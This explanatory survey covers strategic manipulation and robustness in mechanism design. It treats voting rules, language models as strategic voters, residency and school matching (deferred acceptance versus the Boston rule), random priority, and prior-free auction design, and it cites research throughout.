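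Lance Fortnow (2026) reports in *The Exponential Time Refutation* that in October 2026 OpenAI released an AI-found, machine-checked refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis. The hypothesis held that 3-SAT, a logic problem, needs exponential time. Its refutation removes a standard reason for believing that the hardest of these manipulation problems take exponential time. They remain NP-hard, however, and whether any NP-hard problem can be solved in polynomial time is still unknown.

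### Rules that are hard to learn to manipulate

Holliday, Kristoffersen and Pacuit (2024), in *Learning to Manipulate Under Limited Information*, measured the difficulty of manipulation in another way. They trained more than 100,000 small neural networks to manipulate eight voting rules in elections with 5 to 21 voters and 3 to 6 candidates. Each network received one voter's preferences and partial information about the electorate, such as which candidate a majority preferred in each pair. They computed the voter's best ballots from everyone's preferences and trained the network to choose one of them.

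In two of the three models of voters' preferences, sufficiently large networks learned to gain by manipulating all eight rules. One of these was Nanson's rule, which repeatedly eliminates every candidate with a below-average Borda score and is NP-hard to manipulate when the number of candidates can grow. In the third model, voters and candidates are points on a plane, and voters prefer nearby candidates. Even the best networks could not learn to gain in this model by manipulating Nanson's rule, Minimax or Split Cycle, all of which rely on head-to-head majorities.

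A manipulator who knew every ballot could gain more under instant runoff than under some other rules, but the trained networks gained little under it. Both could easily manipulate Borda. Ranking the rules by how much a fully informed manipulator could gain would therefore have put them in the wrong order for the networks.

The kind of information also mattered. With six candidates, knowing how many first-place votes each had was almost useless except under plurality. But a network that knew only who would win if everyone voted honestly could get 30–40% of the ideal manipulator's gain under instant runoff, and almost nothing, or a loss, under Minimax and Split Cycle.

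### What voters know and what they do

According to Eggers and Vivyan (2019), in *Who votes more strategically?*, voters in a plurality election need to know how much they value each candidate's victory and how each vote they could cast would change each candidate's chance of winning. The incentive to vote strategically is the expected value of the best insincere vote minus that of a sincere vote.

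For example, suppose a voter values a win by A at 10, by B at 6 and by C at 0. One more vote for B has a 1 in 100,000 chance of making B win instead of C. One more vote for A has a 1 in 1,000,000 chance of making A win instead of C, and one more vote for either A or B has a 1 in 1,000,000 chance of deciding between the two. Compared with staying at home, a vote for B is worth 0.000056 points and a vote for A is worth 0.000014. Voting for B is therefore better, but only by 0.000042 points on a ten-point scale. A voter who enjoys supporting A, or hopes to influence A's party for the next election, can easily have a stronger reason to vote for A.

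Many people vote strategically anyway. Eggers and Vivyan studied surveys from the British general elections of 2005, 2010 and 2015, and found that about half of voters cast the correct strategic vote when the incentive was largest. Older voters and richer voters did so more often. The study measured only how people voted, so someone who followed a friend's advice counts as strategic if the advice was right.

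In *How much of an incentive to vote strategically is there* (The Journal of Politics), Andrew Eggers and Tobias Nowacki used 160 election surveys with about 220,000 voters to compare the incentives to vote strategically under plurality and instant runoff. They found that if voters can predict the result fairly precisely and few others vote strategically, the average gain from strategic voting is about five times higher under plurality.

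When predictions were precise and everyone else voted sincerely, the share of voters who could gain by voting strategically was higher on average under instant runoff than under plurality. The gains were smaller under instant runoff, though, and the opportunities tended to disappear as predictions became less precise or other voters more strategic. A designer's choice between the two rules would therefore depend on whether the designer counted the voters with a reason to lie, which favors plurality, or measured how much they could gain, which favors instant runoff.

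Voters do not always respond to a new voting rule as its supporters hope. Many countries elect presidents in two rounds, partly so that people can vote for their favourite in the first. *Is there more strategic voting under plurality or majority runoff?* (2023) uses survey data on 74,063 people in 20 countries between 1988 and 2021. It finds that voters abandoned their favourites for strategic reasons at least as often in the first round of such elections as under plurality.

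### Language models as voters

A language model could do calculations that few voters attempt, but there is little direct evidence yet of how well models manipulate elections. Mousavi Davoudi, Gharagozlou and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Model Voters Strategize?*, found no peer-reviewed measurements of how often models find a profitable misreport when they know the rule and all the other ballots. They designed a test with 600 small elections, each with five voters and three to five candidates, under five voting rules. A program tries every ballot the model could cast to check whether the model's choice gains anything and whether a better one existed. The prompts ask the model to vote sincerely, to get the best winner it can, to remember the importance of honest voting, or to act as an expert on voting.

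Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues have published the test and some simple baselines, but no results for language models. Half of the elections have a profitable misreport, and in those a ballot chosen at random succeeds 22% of the time. With only five voters, random ballots succeed most often under instant runoff (30%) and least often under Borda (13%) among the five rules. Holliday and colleagues found nearly the reverse for trained networks with partial information.

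Even a good score on this test would not show that a model could manipulate a large election, where nobody sees the other ballots in advance. Holliday and colleagues point out that people might also use a neural network to help them manipulate. A network that advised one voter would change little in a large electorate, but one that gave coordinated advice to many voters might gather the √n votes needed to swing a close race.

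## Hospital and school matching: when manipulation pays in practice

A matching market gives each participant a different partner, unlike an election, where everyone gets the same winner. New doctors and hospitals rank each other, and a clearinghouse uses both sets of rankings to assign doctors to jobs. Participants who misreport their rankings want a better match, so they are self-interested optimizers, like voters.

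A matching is stable if no doctor and hospital would both prefer each other to what they got. In an unstable matching, such a pair could ignore the clearinghouse and make a private deal. Before American hospitals set up a clearinghouse in the early 1950s, they competed for students by hiring ever earlier, and by the 1940s they were typically signing contracts two years before the job began.

David Gale and Lloyd Shapley showed in 1962 that a stable matching always exists in a simple market, and that a procedure called deferred acceptance finds one. Each applicant applies to their first choice. If each hospital has one job, it provisionally holds the best applicant it has seen and rejects the others. Rejected applicants then apply to their next choices, and the process repeats until there are no more rejections.

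| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Lake | City | Hill |
| Ben | City | Lake | Hill |
| Cal | City | Lake | Hill |
| City | Ana | Cal | Ben |
| Lake | Cal | Ana | Ben |
| Hill | Ana | Ben | Cal |

Ana applies to Lake, while Ben and Cal apply to City. City holds Cal and rejects Ben. Ben then applies to Lake, which rejects him because it prefers Ana, and he ends up at Hill. Ana and Cal both get their first choices.

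If the hospitals make the offers instead, City and Hill both approach Ana, and Lake approaches Cal. Ana holds City's offer and rejects Hill's, Hill turns to Ben, and the process stops. City and Lake now have their first choices, and Ana and Cal have their second.

These are the only two stable matchings, so any procedure that always produces a stable matching must pick one of them. If it picks the one the applicants prefer, City can list only Ana, which leaves the hospitals' preferred matching as the only stable one. If it picks the one the hospitals prefer, Ana can list only Lake, which leaves the applicants' preferred matching as the only stable one. *The Economics of Matching* (Roth, 1982) used an example of this size to prove that no stable procedure is strategy-proof for both sides. It also proved that deferred acceptance is strategy-proof for whichever side makes the offers. Like the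 Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, the negative result shows only that some profitable misreport exists.

### The residency match

In the mid-1990s American medical students began to suspect that their clearinghouse, the National Resident Matching Program, favoured hospitals and that applicants could game it. Its algorithm mainly had the hospitals' training programmes make the offers. The organization commissioned a new algorithm in which applicants made the offers, and a comparison of the two. Roth and Peranson describe the results in *The Redesign of the Matching Market for American Physicians* (1999).

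No theorem applied directly, because the real market was more complicated than the simple model. For example, about 4% of applicants took part as couples who wanted jobs near each other, and a market with couples may have no stable matching. Roth and Peranson therefore ran both algorithms on the lists that applicants and programmes submitted in five years between 1987 and 1996.

Roth and Peranson could not try every false list for every participant. But in a simple market, an applicant who can gain from any false list can gain just as much by cutting the true list short, as Ana did. They checked that this was nearly true of the real market too, then cut every applicant's list just above the job they had received. Most of these applicants ended up with no job. Roth and Peranson restored the full lists of everyone who had not done better, ran the match again, and repeated this until the group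 stopped shrinking. They did the same for programmes. The final counts are upper limits on how many could gain from cutting their own lists, since some of these participants may have benefited from somebody else's shortened list.

| Year | Applicants | Could gain, old algorithm | Could gain, new algorithm | Programmes | Could gain, old algorithm | Could gain, new algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
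| 1987 | 20,071 | 12 | 0 | 3,170 | 15 | 27 |
| 1993 | 20,916 | 22 | 0 | 3,622 | 12 | 28 |
| 1994 | 22,353 | 13 | 2 | 3,662 | 15 | 27 |
| 1995 | 22,937 | 16 | 2 | 3,745 | 23 | 36 |
| 1996 | 24,749 | 11 | 9 | 3,758 | 14 | 18 |

Even in the worst year for the old algorithm, at most about 1 applicant in 950 could have gained by manipulation. A closer check of 1995 cut the two estimates for programmes from 23 to 12 and from 36 to 22. Programmes can also misreport how many jobs they have, but at most 44 could have gained that way in any year. The clearinghouse adopted the new algorithm and first used it in 1998.

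Roth and Peranson treated the submitted lists as honest, but if everyone had already manipulated as well as they could, few further opportunities would remain. To address this objection, they created artificial markets in which they knew the true preferences. With 15 programmes on each list and more than 10,000 applicants, fewer than 0.1% of applicants got different jobs under the two algorithms, close to the share in the real data. In a simple market, only those applicants can gain by misreporting when programmes make the offers.

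### Why short lists leave few openings

The length of the lists mattered a great deal. When 1,000 simulated applicants with unrelated tastes ranked all 1,000 positions, over 90% of them had more than one possible stable match. Real applicants rank only the places where they have had interviews, and they don't have time for 1,000 interviews.

Suppose a hospital rejects an acceptable doctor in the hope of getting a better one. The rejected doctor applies to the next hospital on his list and may displace someone there, who then applies elsewhere. The first hospital gains only if this chain brings it a doctor it prefers. But the chain stops as soon as it reaches an unfilled job or a doctor with nowhere left to apply. Short lists make both endings common, and a large market has many vacancies where the chain can stop before it returns to the first hospital.

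Immorlica and Mahdian turned this reasoning into a theorem in *Marriage, Honesty, and Stability* (2003). In their model, participants on one side may have any preferences, and each participant on the other side independently draws a list of k names, with popular names more likely to come up. If k stays fixed as the market grows, the share of participants with more than one possible stable partner tends to zero, and only those participants can gain by lying when everyone else is honest. Kojima and Pathak reached a similar conclusion for schools and hospitals that take several people each in *Incentives and Stability in Large Two-Sided Matching Markets* (2009).

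The theorem explains the pattern better than it predicts its size. If all names are equally popular, Immorlica and Mahdian's bound on the expected number of participants on one side who have more than one stable partner is e^(k+1) + k², where k is the length of the list. For lists of three names, that is about 64 people, however large the market. For lists of 15, it is 8.9 million, which is too high to be useful in a market with 20,000 jobs. The evidence that manipulation is rare at realistic list lengths comes from the simulations and the real lists.

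### Strategy-proof in the large

Azevedo and Budish (2019), in *Strategy-proofness in the Large*, give a general standard for mechanisms whose opportunities for manipulation fade as the market grows. Suppose the other participants' reports are independent draws from a distribution m that gives every possible report some chance. Write u_t[φⁿ(t′, m)] for the expected payoff, in a market of n participants, to someone whose true preferences are t and who reports t′. The mechanism is strategy-proof in the large if, for every such m and every ε > 0, all sufficiently large markets satisfy

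u_t[φⁿ(t, m)] ≥ u_t[φⁿ(t′, m)] − ε for all t and t′.

Under this standard, nobody in a big enough market can expect to gain more than a negligible amount by lying. The standard averages the gain over the other participants' reports rather than checking every possible set of them, but that average must be negligible whatever distribution the reports come from.

The argument for it resembles the one about prices in a large economy, where a single shopper cannot change the price of bread. Suppose schools use lottery numbers to decide between applicants. Each school ends up with a cutoff, the worst lottery number it admits. In a large market, one student's list barely moves the cutoffs. If each student gets the school they ranked highest among those whose cutoffs they meet, an honest list is the best they can submit.

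### The Boston rule

Boston used to assign school places by a rule like deferred acceptance, except that every acceptance is final. In the first round, each school fills its places from the students who ranked it first. If any places remain, it then considers those who ranked it second. Atila Abdulkadiroğlu and Tayfun Sönmez drew attention in 2003 to the incentive this gives students to misreport their preferences.

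Suppose 300 families all prefer school A to B and B to C, and each school has 100 places. Each family values a place at A at 10 points, B at 8 and C at 0, and a lottery breaks ties. If everyone is honest, each family has an equal chance of each school, worth 6 points on average. If one family instead ranks B first, it is certain to get B, which is worth 8 points. Under deferred acceptance, ranking B first would gain the family nothing, because a student with a good enough lottery number for B would get in anyway after being turned away from A.

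With 300,000 families and the number of places scaled in proportion, the gain would still be 2 points. The Boston rule is therefore not strategy-proof in the large. The cutoff a family faces at B depends on where it ranks B, so the family can change which cutoff applies to it even if it can't influence the cutoffs themselves.

Now suppose 80 informed families rank B first and the other 220 stay honest. The informed families get 8 points each. The honest families are more likely to get into A, but only 20 places at B are left for those who miss out, so an honest family's risk of ending up at C rises from 33% to 45%. The honest families' average falls to about 5.3 points, and their total loss equals the informed families' total gain. Parag Pathak and Tayfun Sönmez reported in 2008 that a Boston parents' group met to discuss such strategies. In their model, honest families in effect lose priority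 to strategic ones at every school except the one they rank first. Boston had by then switched to deferred acceptance, but many other places still use the old rule.

The residency match and the Boston rule can both be manipulated, so a theorem about whether a profitable misreport exists cannot distinguish them, but they differ greatly in practice. An applicant in the old residency match needed to know where to cut the list, which depended on thousands of other people's lists, and cutting it one place too high meant having no job. A Boston parent only needed to know which schools filled up in the first round, and last year's figures would usually be a good guide. Almost no residency applicant could gain by misreporting, while in the school example every family can. Manipulation also harms different people in the two systems. When Ana shortens her list, Cal also gets a better job, and City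 and Lake do worse. A parent who manipulates the Boston rule successfully takes a place from a child whose parents told the truth.

The damage can also be hard to see in official figures. Ortega (2025) points out in *A Note on the Strategic Vulnerability of the Boston Mechanism* that policymakers often emphasize the share of students who get their first preference. In the example, that share is 33% when everyone is honest. When the 80 families switch, 60% of students get the school at the top of their submitted list, but still only 33% get the school they really like best.

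### Random priority and total welfare

Sometimes only one side has preferences, as when a university allocates rooms. Under random priority, the organizer puts people in a random order and each takes their favourite of what is left. Nobody can gain by lying, but welfare may suffer because the rule uses only people's rankings and ignores how strongly they prefer one option to another.

Suppose 10,000 people rank 10,000 rooms in the same order, and each person's value for a room ranges from 0 for their least favourite to 1 for their favourite. A hundred of them value each of the top 100 rooms at nearly 1, while everyone else cares only about the best room. Giving the top 100 rooms to those hundred people produces a total value of about 100. Under random priority, the first 100 people in the queue take those rooms, and on average only one of them is among the hundred, so the total is about 2.

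In *Smoothed and Average-case Approximation Ratios of Mechanisms*, Deng, Gao and Zhang (2017) studied the ratio of the best possible total value to the total value under random priority. Earlier work had shown that in the worst case this ratio grows in proportion to √n for n people, and that no strategy-proof mechanism has a worst-case ratio that grows more slowly. Deng and colleagues proved that the average ratio is at most 1 + e, about 3.7, when values are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. They also proved that the ratio stays bounded as n grows if small random noise is added to the worst case.

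Gao and Zhang (2019), in *Average-case Analysis of the Assignment Problem with Independent Preferences*, improved the average-case bound to 1/μ in large markets, where μ is the mean value of an item to a person. For uniform values this is 2. The bound holds because random priority does at least as well as assigning items without regard to preferences, which gives each person μ on average, and no assignment can give anyone more than 1.

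A blind lottery meets the same bound, so the bound doesn't measure what random priority gains by letting people choose. A direct calculation gives a more favourable result. If m items are left and values are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, the next person's favourite is worth m/(m + 1) on average. With 1,000 people, the overall average is above 0.99, so even a perfect assignment would be less than 1% better.

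These results depend on assumptions about preferences. In the basic version, every value apart from the fixed 0s and 1s is an independent draw from a single distribution, so no school or room is more popular than another. Gao and Zhang also allow different distributions for different people and items, which lets some items be popular, provided that two conditions hold:

- The means add up to at least a constant times n², so most values are not negligible.
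- The variances add up to something that grows faster than n.

Values must still be independent of each other. The room example fails the first condition because nearly all its values are close to zero. Whether a real market meets that condition depends on how much people prefer their fifth choice to their fiftieth, which rankings alone don't show. But nobody has a reason to steer random priority towards a bad case, whereas parents do have a reason to steer the Boston rule towards one.

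### When every family has an adviser

Software already bids for participants in some auctions, and a chatbot can also recommend a ranking of schools. Researchers have begun to study matching with language models as participants, as in *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (2026). Existing theory gives some idea of what would happen if everyone got good advice.

Under deferred acceptance with students applying, good advice for students is to rank schools honestly. People still make mistakes under strategy-proof rules, such as leaving out a school that might have admitted them, but the survey *Allocating Students to Schools* (2025) finds that most of these mistakes rarely change anyone's placement.

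The Boston rule would change much more. In the example with three schools, universal advice removes the advantage of being informed. About 167 families rank A first, 133 rank B first, and everyone averages 6 points again. With more varied tastes, students as a group can lose. Ortega considers n students and n single-place schools with random preferences and priorities. If everyone is honest, about 63% get their first choice under the Boston rule, compared with 50% under random priority. But when students all respond optimally to one another, the Boston share falls towards zero as n grows, at least as fast as 1/log n.

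Ortega also reports that with 1,000 students, the average student gets their 7th choice when students report honestly and their 145th in the worst equilibrium. These numbers are log n and n/log n for n = 1,000, so they are better read as orders of magnitude than as forecasts. In the best equilibrium, the average is also of order log n. The model assumes that students know all the preferences and priorities, which is unrealistic for parents but less so for a company that advises most of a city. The model's equilibrium outcomes are exactly the stable matchings, and deferred acceptance gives students the best of those, so if every family has a perfect adviser, the Boston rule can do no better for students than deferred acceptance.

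The residency match looks safer, since Roth and Peranson already assumed in their counts that each manipulator knows everyone else's list. A cleverer adviser could not help more applicants gain by manipulating alone. The larger risk is probably that software makes applications and interviews easier, which would lengthen the lists. Short lists are a large part of why so few people can gain.

A designer could also build the adviser into the mechanism. Azevedo and Budish (2011) proved that, for a manipulable mechanism with suitable equilibria, there is another mechanism that is strategy-proof in the large and gives the same results in the limit. Participants report their true preferences, and the mechanism computes the strategic reports for them.

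## Auctions: designing without knowing what bidders believe

School places and hospital jobs go to people without any payment for the place itself. In an auction the winner pays, and a seller who wants revenue has to guess what bidders would be willing to pay. Bidders are self-interested optimizers whose interests conflict with the designer's more directly than a student's do, because the seller loses every dollar the winner saves.

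In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. This rule is strategy-proof because a bid decides only whether its bidder wins, not what that bidder pays. Bidding above your true value can only add wins that cost more than the item is worth to you, and bidding below it can only lose you profitable ones. The rule stays strategy-proof if the seller adds a reserve price, the lowest price at which the item can sell. To choose the reserve price, the seller needs a prior, an assumed probability distribution over what the bidders want or know.

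### An auction built on a prior

Suppose there is one bidder, whose value for the item is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. At a price of r, the item sells with probability 1 − r, so the seller earns r(1 − r) on average. The best price is 1/2, which earns an average of 1/4.

In *Optimal Auction Design* (1981), Myerson extended this reasoning to several bidders whose values are independent of each other. Let F(t) be the probability that a bidder's value is at most t, and f(t) the density at t. The seller should rank bidders by

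c(t) = t − (1 − F(t)) / f(t).

This is the extra revenue per additional buyer from lowering a price slightly at t. The new buyer pays t, but everyone who would have bought at the higher price now pays a little less. If values are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, c(t) = 2t − 1, which is zero at t = 1/2. If all bidders' values have the same distribution, c(t) rises with t, and the item is worth nothing to the seller, then the best auction is a second-price auction with its reserve price where c(t) is zero. This reserve price doesn't depend on the number of bidders. With two bidders in the uniform example, the reserve price raises average revenue from 1/3 to 5/12, even though the item goes unsold a quarter of the time.

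A wrong prior reduces the seller's revenue, but bidders still have no reason to lie. Small errors lose little revenue here, since a price of 0.4 still earns 0.24 from a single bidder. But if values run from 0 to 0.4, the item never sells at a price of 1/2, while a price of 0.2 would have earned 0.1. Myerson gave the usual "garbage-in, garbage-out" warning about the method.

The method has worked in practice with a rough prior. Roughgarden (2016), in *Revenue-Maximizing Auctions*, describes an experiment that Michael Ostrovsky and Michael Schwarz ran at Yahoo in 2008. The company had been using a reserve price of 10 cents for every search term on which it sold advertisements. Ostrovsky and Schwarz fitted a distribution to past bids for each of about half a million terms and found that the best reserve price was often 30 or 40 cents. Yahoo cautiously moved only halfway to the calculated prices,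 and revenue rose by several percent. (Learning from past bids can itself give bidders a reason to bid low.)

### Side bets

Myerson's main result assumes that one bidder's value reveals nothing about another's. He also gave an example without that assumption, in which two bidders each value an item at either 10 or 100. Each bidder is equally likely to have either value, but their values match two times out of three, so a bidder's own value is evidence about the rival's. The following auction is optimal.

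| Reported values | Probability | Outcome | Seller's revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both 100 | 1/3 | One bidder, chosen at random, buys for 100 | 100 |
| One 100, one 10 | 1/3 | The first buys for 100, and the second pays 30 for nothing | 130 |
| Both 10 | 1/3 | One bidder, chosen at random, gets the item and 5 in cash, and the other gets 15 in cash | −20 |

The seller charges the winner their full reported value and makes anyone who reports 10 accept a side bet. The bidder pays 30 if the rival reports 100 and receives 15 if the rival reports 10. For a bidder who honestly reports 10, the bet is worth 2/3 × 15 − 1/3 × 30 = 0. A bidder who values the item at 100 thinks the rival probably does too, so for them the same bet is worth 1/3 × 15 − 2/3 × 30 = −15. This exactly cancels the 15 they would otherwise gain on average by reporting 10, from a one-in-six chance of buying the item for 90 less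 than its value to them. The seller earns 70 on average, which equals the average of the higher of the two values, so the bidders make no profit on average.

Cremer and McLean (1988), in *Full Extraction of the Surplus in Bayesian and Dominant Strategy Auctions*, worked out exactly when a seller can earn as much as if every bidder's willingness to pay were public. Roughly, bidders with different values must hold sufficiently different beliefs about their rivals.

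The bets have to match those beliefs. Suppose the bidders in the example know they agree 60% of the time, while the seller still assumes two times in three. An honest bidder with a value of 10 now loses 3 on average and would rather not take part. A bidder with a value of 100 gains 6 by claiming 10. Honesty is therefore no longer an equilibrium (a set of strategies in which no bidder gains by changing strategy alone). Both bidders always claiming 10 is still an equilibrium, and the seller then pays out 20 every time. Myerson noted that this equilibrium exists even when the seller's prior is right, although other optimal auctions avoid it.

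If the bidders agree 70% of the time instead, they still do best by being honest, and each low-value bidder gains only 1.5 on average. A cautious seller could therefore leave a margin for error, but the side bets add little revenue. In the original example, a plain price of 100 earns 66⅔, only 3⅓ less than the side bets, and Myerson showed that no auction can earn more than the plain price without sometimes paying the bidders. If the bidders agree 60% of the time, the plain price earns 70.

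Side bets also work only if a bidder's beliefs reveal the bidder's value. If someone with a value of 10 and someone with a value of 100 might hold the same beliefs about their rivals, no bet can separate them. Heifetz and Neeman (2006), in *On the Generic (Im)Possibility of Full Surplus Extraction in Mechanism Design*, showed that the earlier result depends on the family of priors considered. Full extraction is usually possible among priors with a fixed, finite number of possibilities. But it is rarely possible if the family also contains every mixture of its members and beliefs fail to reveal values under at least one of them.

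### What Wilson asked for

A fact is common knowledge if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. In 1987 the economist Robert Wilson wrote that the rules of trade may be common knowledge, but that game theorists also assume common knowledge of things like one person's probability estimate of another's preferences. He concluded that "only by repeated weakening of common knowledge assumptions will the theory approximate reality."

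Economists call this the Wilson doctrine, though they have drawn different lessons from it. The simplest is that the rules of a mechanism should not refer to the prior. A second-price auction without a reserve price meets this requirement, unlike Myerson's auctions. Such rules are usually called "detail-free", a term that Bergemann and Morris (2012), in *An Introduction into Robust Mechanism Design*, trace to a later paper by Partha Dasgupta and Eric Maskin. Wilson wrote in 1985 that trading rules should be "belief-free".

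Bergemann and Morris think that if the best mechanism in a model is too delicate to use, the model has probably left something out. They propose a richer type space. A bidder's type is everything the bidder privately knows, including beliefs about others, and a type space lists the possible types. Myerson's example has only two types per bidder, so each value comes with a single belief about the rival. In a richer space, bidders with a value of 10 could hold many beliefs about the rival. Assuming less common knowledge means allowing more types. Bergemann and Morris then ask which mechanisms are best, without ruling out complicated ones in advance.

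Other researchers read Wilson as a reason to apply the maxmin rule. *Informational Robustness in Mechanism Design* (Brooks and Du, 2025) explains that Kim-Sau Chung and Jeffrey Ely did this in 2007. In their model, the seller knows how values are distributed but not what bidders believe about one another, and judges each auction by its revenue under the worst beliefs. For suitably regular distributions, no auction earns more by this measure than the best strategy-proof one. However, the beliefs that make this true are odd, because bidders who differed only in their information could not hold them.

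In the passage, Wilson asked for weaker assumptions and did not mention worst cases. A researcher can weaken an assumption without supposing that the least favourable alternative is true.

### One more bidder

Jeremy Bulow and Paul Klemperer found in 1996 that a seller can often make up for not knowing the prior by attracting more bidders. In the example with values spread evenly from 0 to 1, a seller who knows the prior and faces one bidder earns 1/4 on average. A seller who doesn't know the prior, sets no reserve price and faces two bidders earns the lower of the two values, which averages 1/3. Similarly, the informed seller earns 5/12 with two bidders, while the uninformed seller earns 1/2 with three.

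The theorem holds for any number of bidders, n. If their values are drawn independently from the same distribution, and that distribution is regular in Myerson's sense (c(t) never falls as t rises), a second-price auction with n + 1 bidders and no reserve price earns at least as much as the best possible auction with n. Roughgarden uses this to show that, with n bidders, the plain second-price auction earns at least (n − 1)/n of the best possible revenue, or 90% with ten. He draws the practical lesson that recruiting another serious bidder is worth more than fine-tuning the auction.

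The seller doesn't need to know the prior, but the prior still has to meet the theorem's conditions. Brown University's *The Bulow-Klemperer Theorem* (2025) describes a case that violates them, in which one bidder's value is huge and everyone else's is close to zero. The second-price auction then sells the item for almost nothing, no matter how many low-value bidders join.

### The case for the hardest environment

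According to Brooks and Du, Myerson's theory grew out of three small auction problems that he solved by computer in the late 1970s, using the simplex method. In the first two, bidders' values were correlated, and the seller earned as much as if there were no private information. In the third, values were independent, and the seller earned less because of private information. Myerson built his theory on the third case, and auction designers still use the results.

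Brooks and Du think it was no accident that the hardest of the three cases was also the most useful. They define two quantities:

- The potential of an environment is the highest payoff the designer can get in it from any mechanism and any equilibrium.
- The guarantee of a mechanism is the lowest payoff it gives the designer in any environment and any equilibrium.

An environment here describes what each participant privately knows. Brooks and Du look for mechanisms with the highest guarantee and environments with the lowest potential. No guarantee can exceed any potential, so if a mechanism's guarantee equals an environment's potential, no other mechanism has a higher guarantee and no other environment has a lower potential.

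Brooks and Du argue that hard environments tend to be simple because complicated information often helps the designer. When bidders know a lot about one another, the seller can use that knowledge in side bets. The seller can also benefit when buyers know little. A buyer who knows only that an item's value is spread evenly between 0 and 1 will pay the average, 1/2, which is twice what the seller could expect to get from a buyer who knows the exact value. The designer does worst when people learn little from their private information except how strongly to object to the designer's plans, and can exaggerate slightly. Brooks and Du proved that there is always a hardest environment with approximately this form, and a mechanism with the highest guarantee that has a matching form.

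They also argue that a high guarantee makes a mechanism portable, meaning it keeps working when the environment differs from the one its designer had in mind. Myerson's side bets are not portable, as the change from 67% to 60% showed.

### The case against it

Brooks and Du argue both for and against designing for the worst case in their paper, subtitled "A Case for (and Against) the Worst Case". Suppose one mechanism gives the designer a payoff of 1 in every environment, while another gives 2 in every environment but one, where it gives 0. A designer who maximizes the guaranteed payoff must choose the first, even though the second is better on average whenever the bad environment has a probability below one half. They conclude that a designer should check whether the worst case is plausible before guarding against it.

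Sometimes the criterion gives no basis for choosing between mechanisms. Suppose a buyer values a car at $1,000 more than its owner does, and the owner's value is equally likely to be $0 or $2,500. Everyone knows a sale would benefit both sides, but Brooks and Du show that some pattern of private information prevents almost all trade under any mechanism without an outside subsidy. The highest guarantee is therefore zero, and every mechanism that protects both sides from loss achieves it. The cache policies that all missed 100% of requests had the same problem. Under a more ordinary pattern, in which only the owner knows what the car is worth, the car would still sell when the owner values it at $0.

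The criterion gives a stranger answer for voting or taxation, where people cannot opt out. The worst case is that nobody knows anything useful, so the designer might as well ignore the ballots and pick whatever looked best beforehand. Brooks and Du suggest assuming a minimum level of knowledge, but the theory for that is unfinished. They admit that their approach has not yet justified the independent-values model that inspired it, and that they have no general definition of simplicity. They see maximizing the guarantee as a heuristic for finding new designs, and would judge each design on its merits.

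Bidders have some control over which equilibrium they play, and the ones that are bad for the seller can be profitable for them. In a second-price auction, one bidder can bid very high while the others stay out, so that the winner pays almost nothing. Brooks and Du cite an argument that this is a realistic way to collude in repeated auctions, with bidders taking turns to win. Bidders don't arrange their beliefs about one another to hurt the seller, so a pessimistic assumption about equilibria seems easier to justify than one about information.

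### Guarantees that stop at the edge

A maxmin designer still has to decide which cases to include. *Robust Robustness* (Ball and Kattwinkel, 2024) shows how much can depend on that choice. Suppose a seller knows only that the median buyer would pay 100. A price of 100 sells at least half the time, so it guarantees an average revenue of 50, and no other way of selling guarantees as much. But if the true median is 99, every buyer might be willing to pay exactly 99, and the seller would earn nothing at a price of 100.

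Ball and Kattwinkel call a guarantee robust if it still approximately holds for priors just outside the assumed set. They found that many published maxmin mechanisms fail this test, including some for pricing, delegation and incentive contracts. The worst-case prior in these models typically puts all its weight on a few exact values, and the best mechanism fits those values closely. Ball and Kattwinkel therefore doubt that robustness explains why such mechanisms are simple, as the simplicity often comes from the artificial prior.

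They remedy this by adding every prior within some chosen distance of the original set and solving the problem again. Even a crude version helps in the pricing example. A price of 90 guarantees 45 for any median of 90 or more, so the seller gives up a tenth of the guarantee to cover errors of up to 10% in the median.

The criticism applies less clearly to Brooks and Du, who report that in their models the guarantee falls at most in proportion to the error in the prior. But Ball and Kattwinkel point out that a model with a fixed list of possible values can only account for errors in the probabilities of those values. If the list includes 100 but not 99, the model leaves out a buyer who will pay 99 instead of 100.

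### Measuring against a benchmark

If a seller knows only that bidders' values lie between 0 and 1, every mechanism has a worst-case revenue of zero, because all the values might be zero. The seller can instead minimize worst-case regret, where regret is the difference between the highest value and the revenue. Regret is zero when nobody wants the item.

A fixed price of 1/2 has a worst-case regret of 1/2, which occurs if the buyer's value is 1 or just below 1/2. The seller can reduce the worst-case regret to 1/e (about 0.37) by drawing the price at random from between 1/e and 1, with density 1/p at price p. A buyer with value v above 1/e then pays v − 1/e on average, so the regret is exactly 1/e, and for lower values it is at most 1/e. This protection against the worst case reduces revenue in the usual case. If values are spread evenly, the random price earns about 0.20 on average, compared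 with 0.25 for a fixed price of 1/2.

*On the Robustness of Second-Price Auctions in Prior-Independent Mechanism Design* (Anunrojwong, Balseiro and Besbes, 2022) extends this to several buyers. The best strategy-proof mechanism is a second-price auction with a random reserve price. When buyers' values are drawn independently from a common distribution, its worst-case regret falls from 0.368 with one buyer to 0.324 with two, but never below about 0.28 with any number of buyers.

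In prior-independent approximation, the benchmark is instead the revenue of the best auction for the true prior, and the seller wants to earn a large share of it under every prior in some family. For two bidders with independent values from the same regular distribution, the plain second-price auction earns at least 50% of that revenue. Hartline, Johnsen and Li (2020), in *Benchmark Design and Prior-independent Optimization*, found the best strategy-proof mechanism that does not depend on the unit of currency. It guarantees about 52% by running a second-price auction about 81% of the time and otherwise offering the item to the higher bidder for about 2.45 times the lower bid.

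That small improvement is expensive if the prior is the even spread from 0 to 1, as a direct calculation shows.

| Auction with two bidders | Share of best revenue, values spread evenly | Share under the worst regular prior |
|---|---|---|
| Second-price, reserve price of 1/2 | 100% | 0% |
| Second-price, no reserve price | 80% | 50% |
| Hartline and colleagues' mixture | 71% | 52% |

Few sellers would give up nine percentage points in an ordinary case to gain two in the worst case. The plain second-price auction therefore looks like the better choice, unless the seller has a particular reason to expect something like the worst prior, in which very few bidders have very high values.

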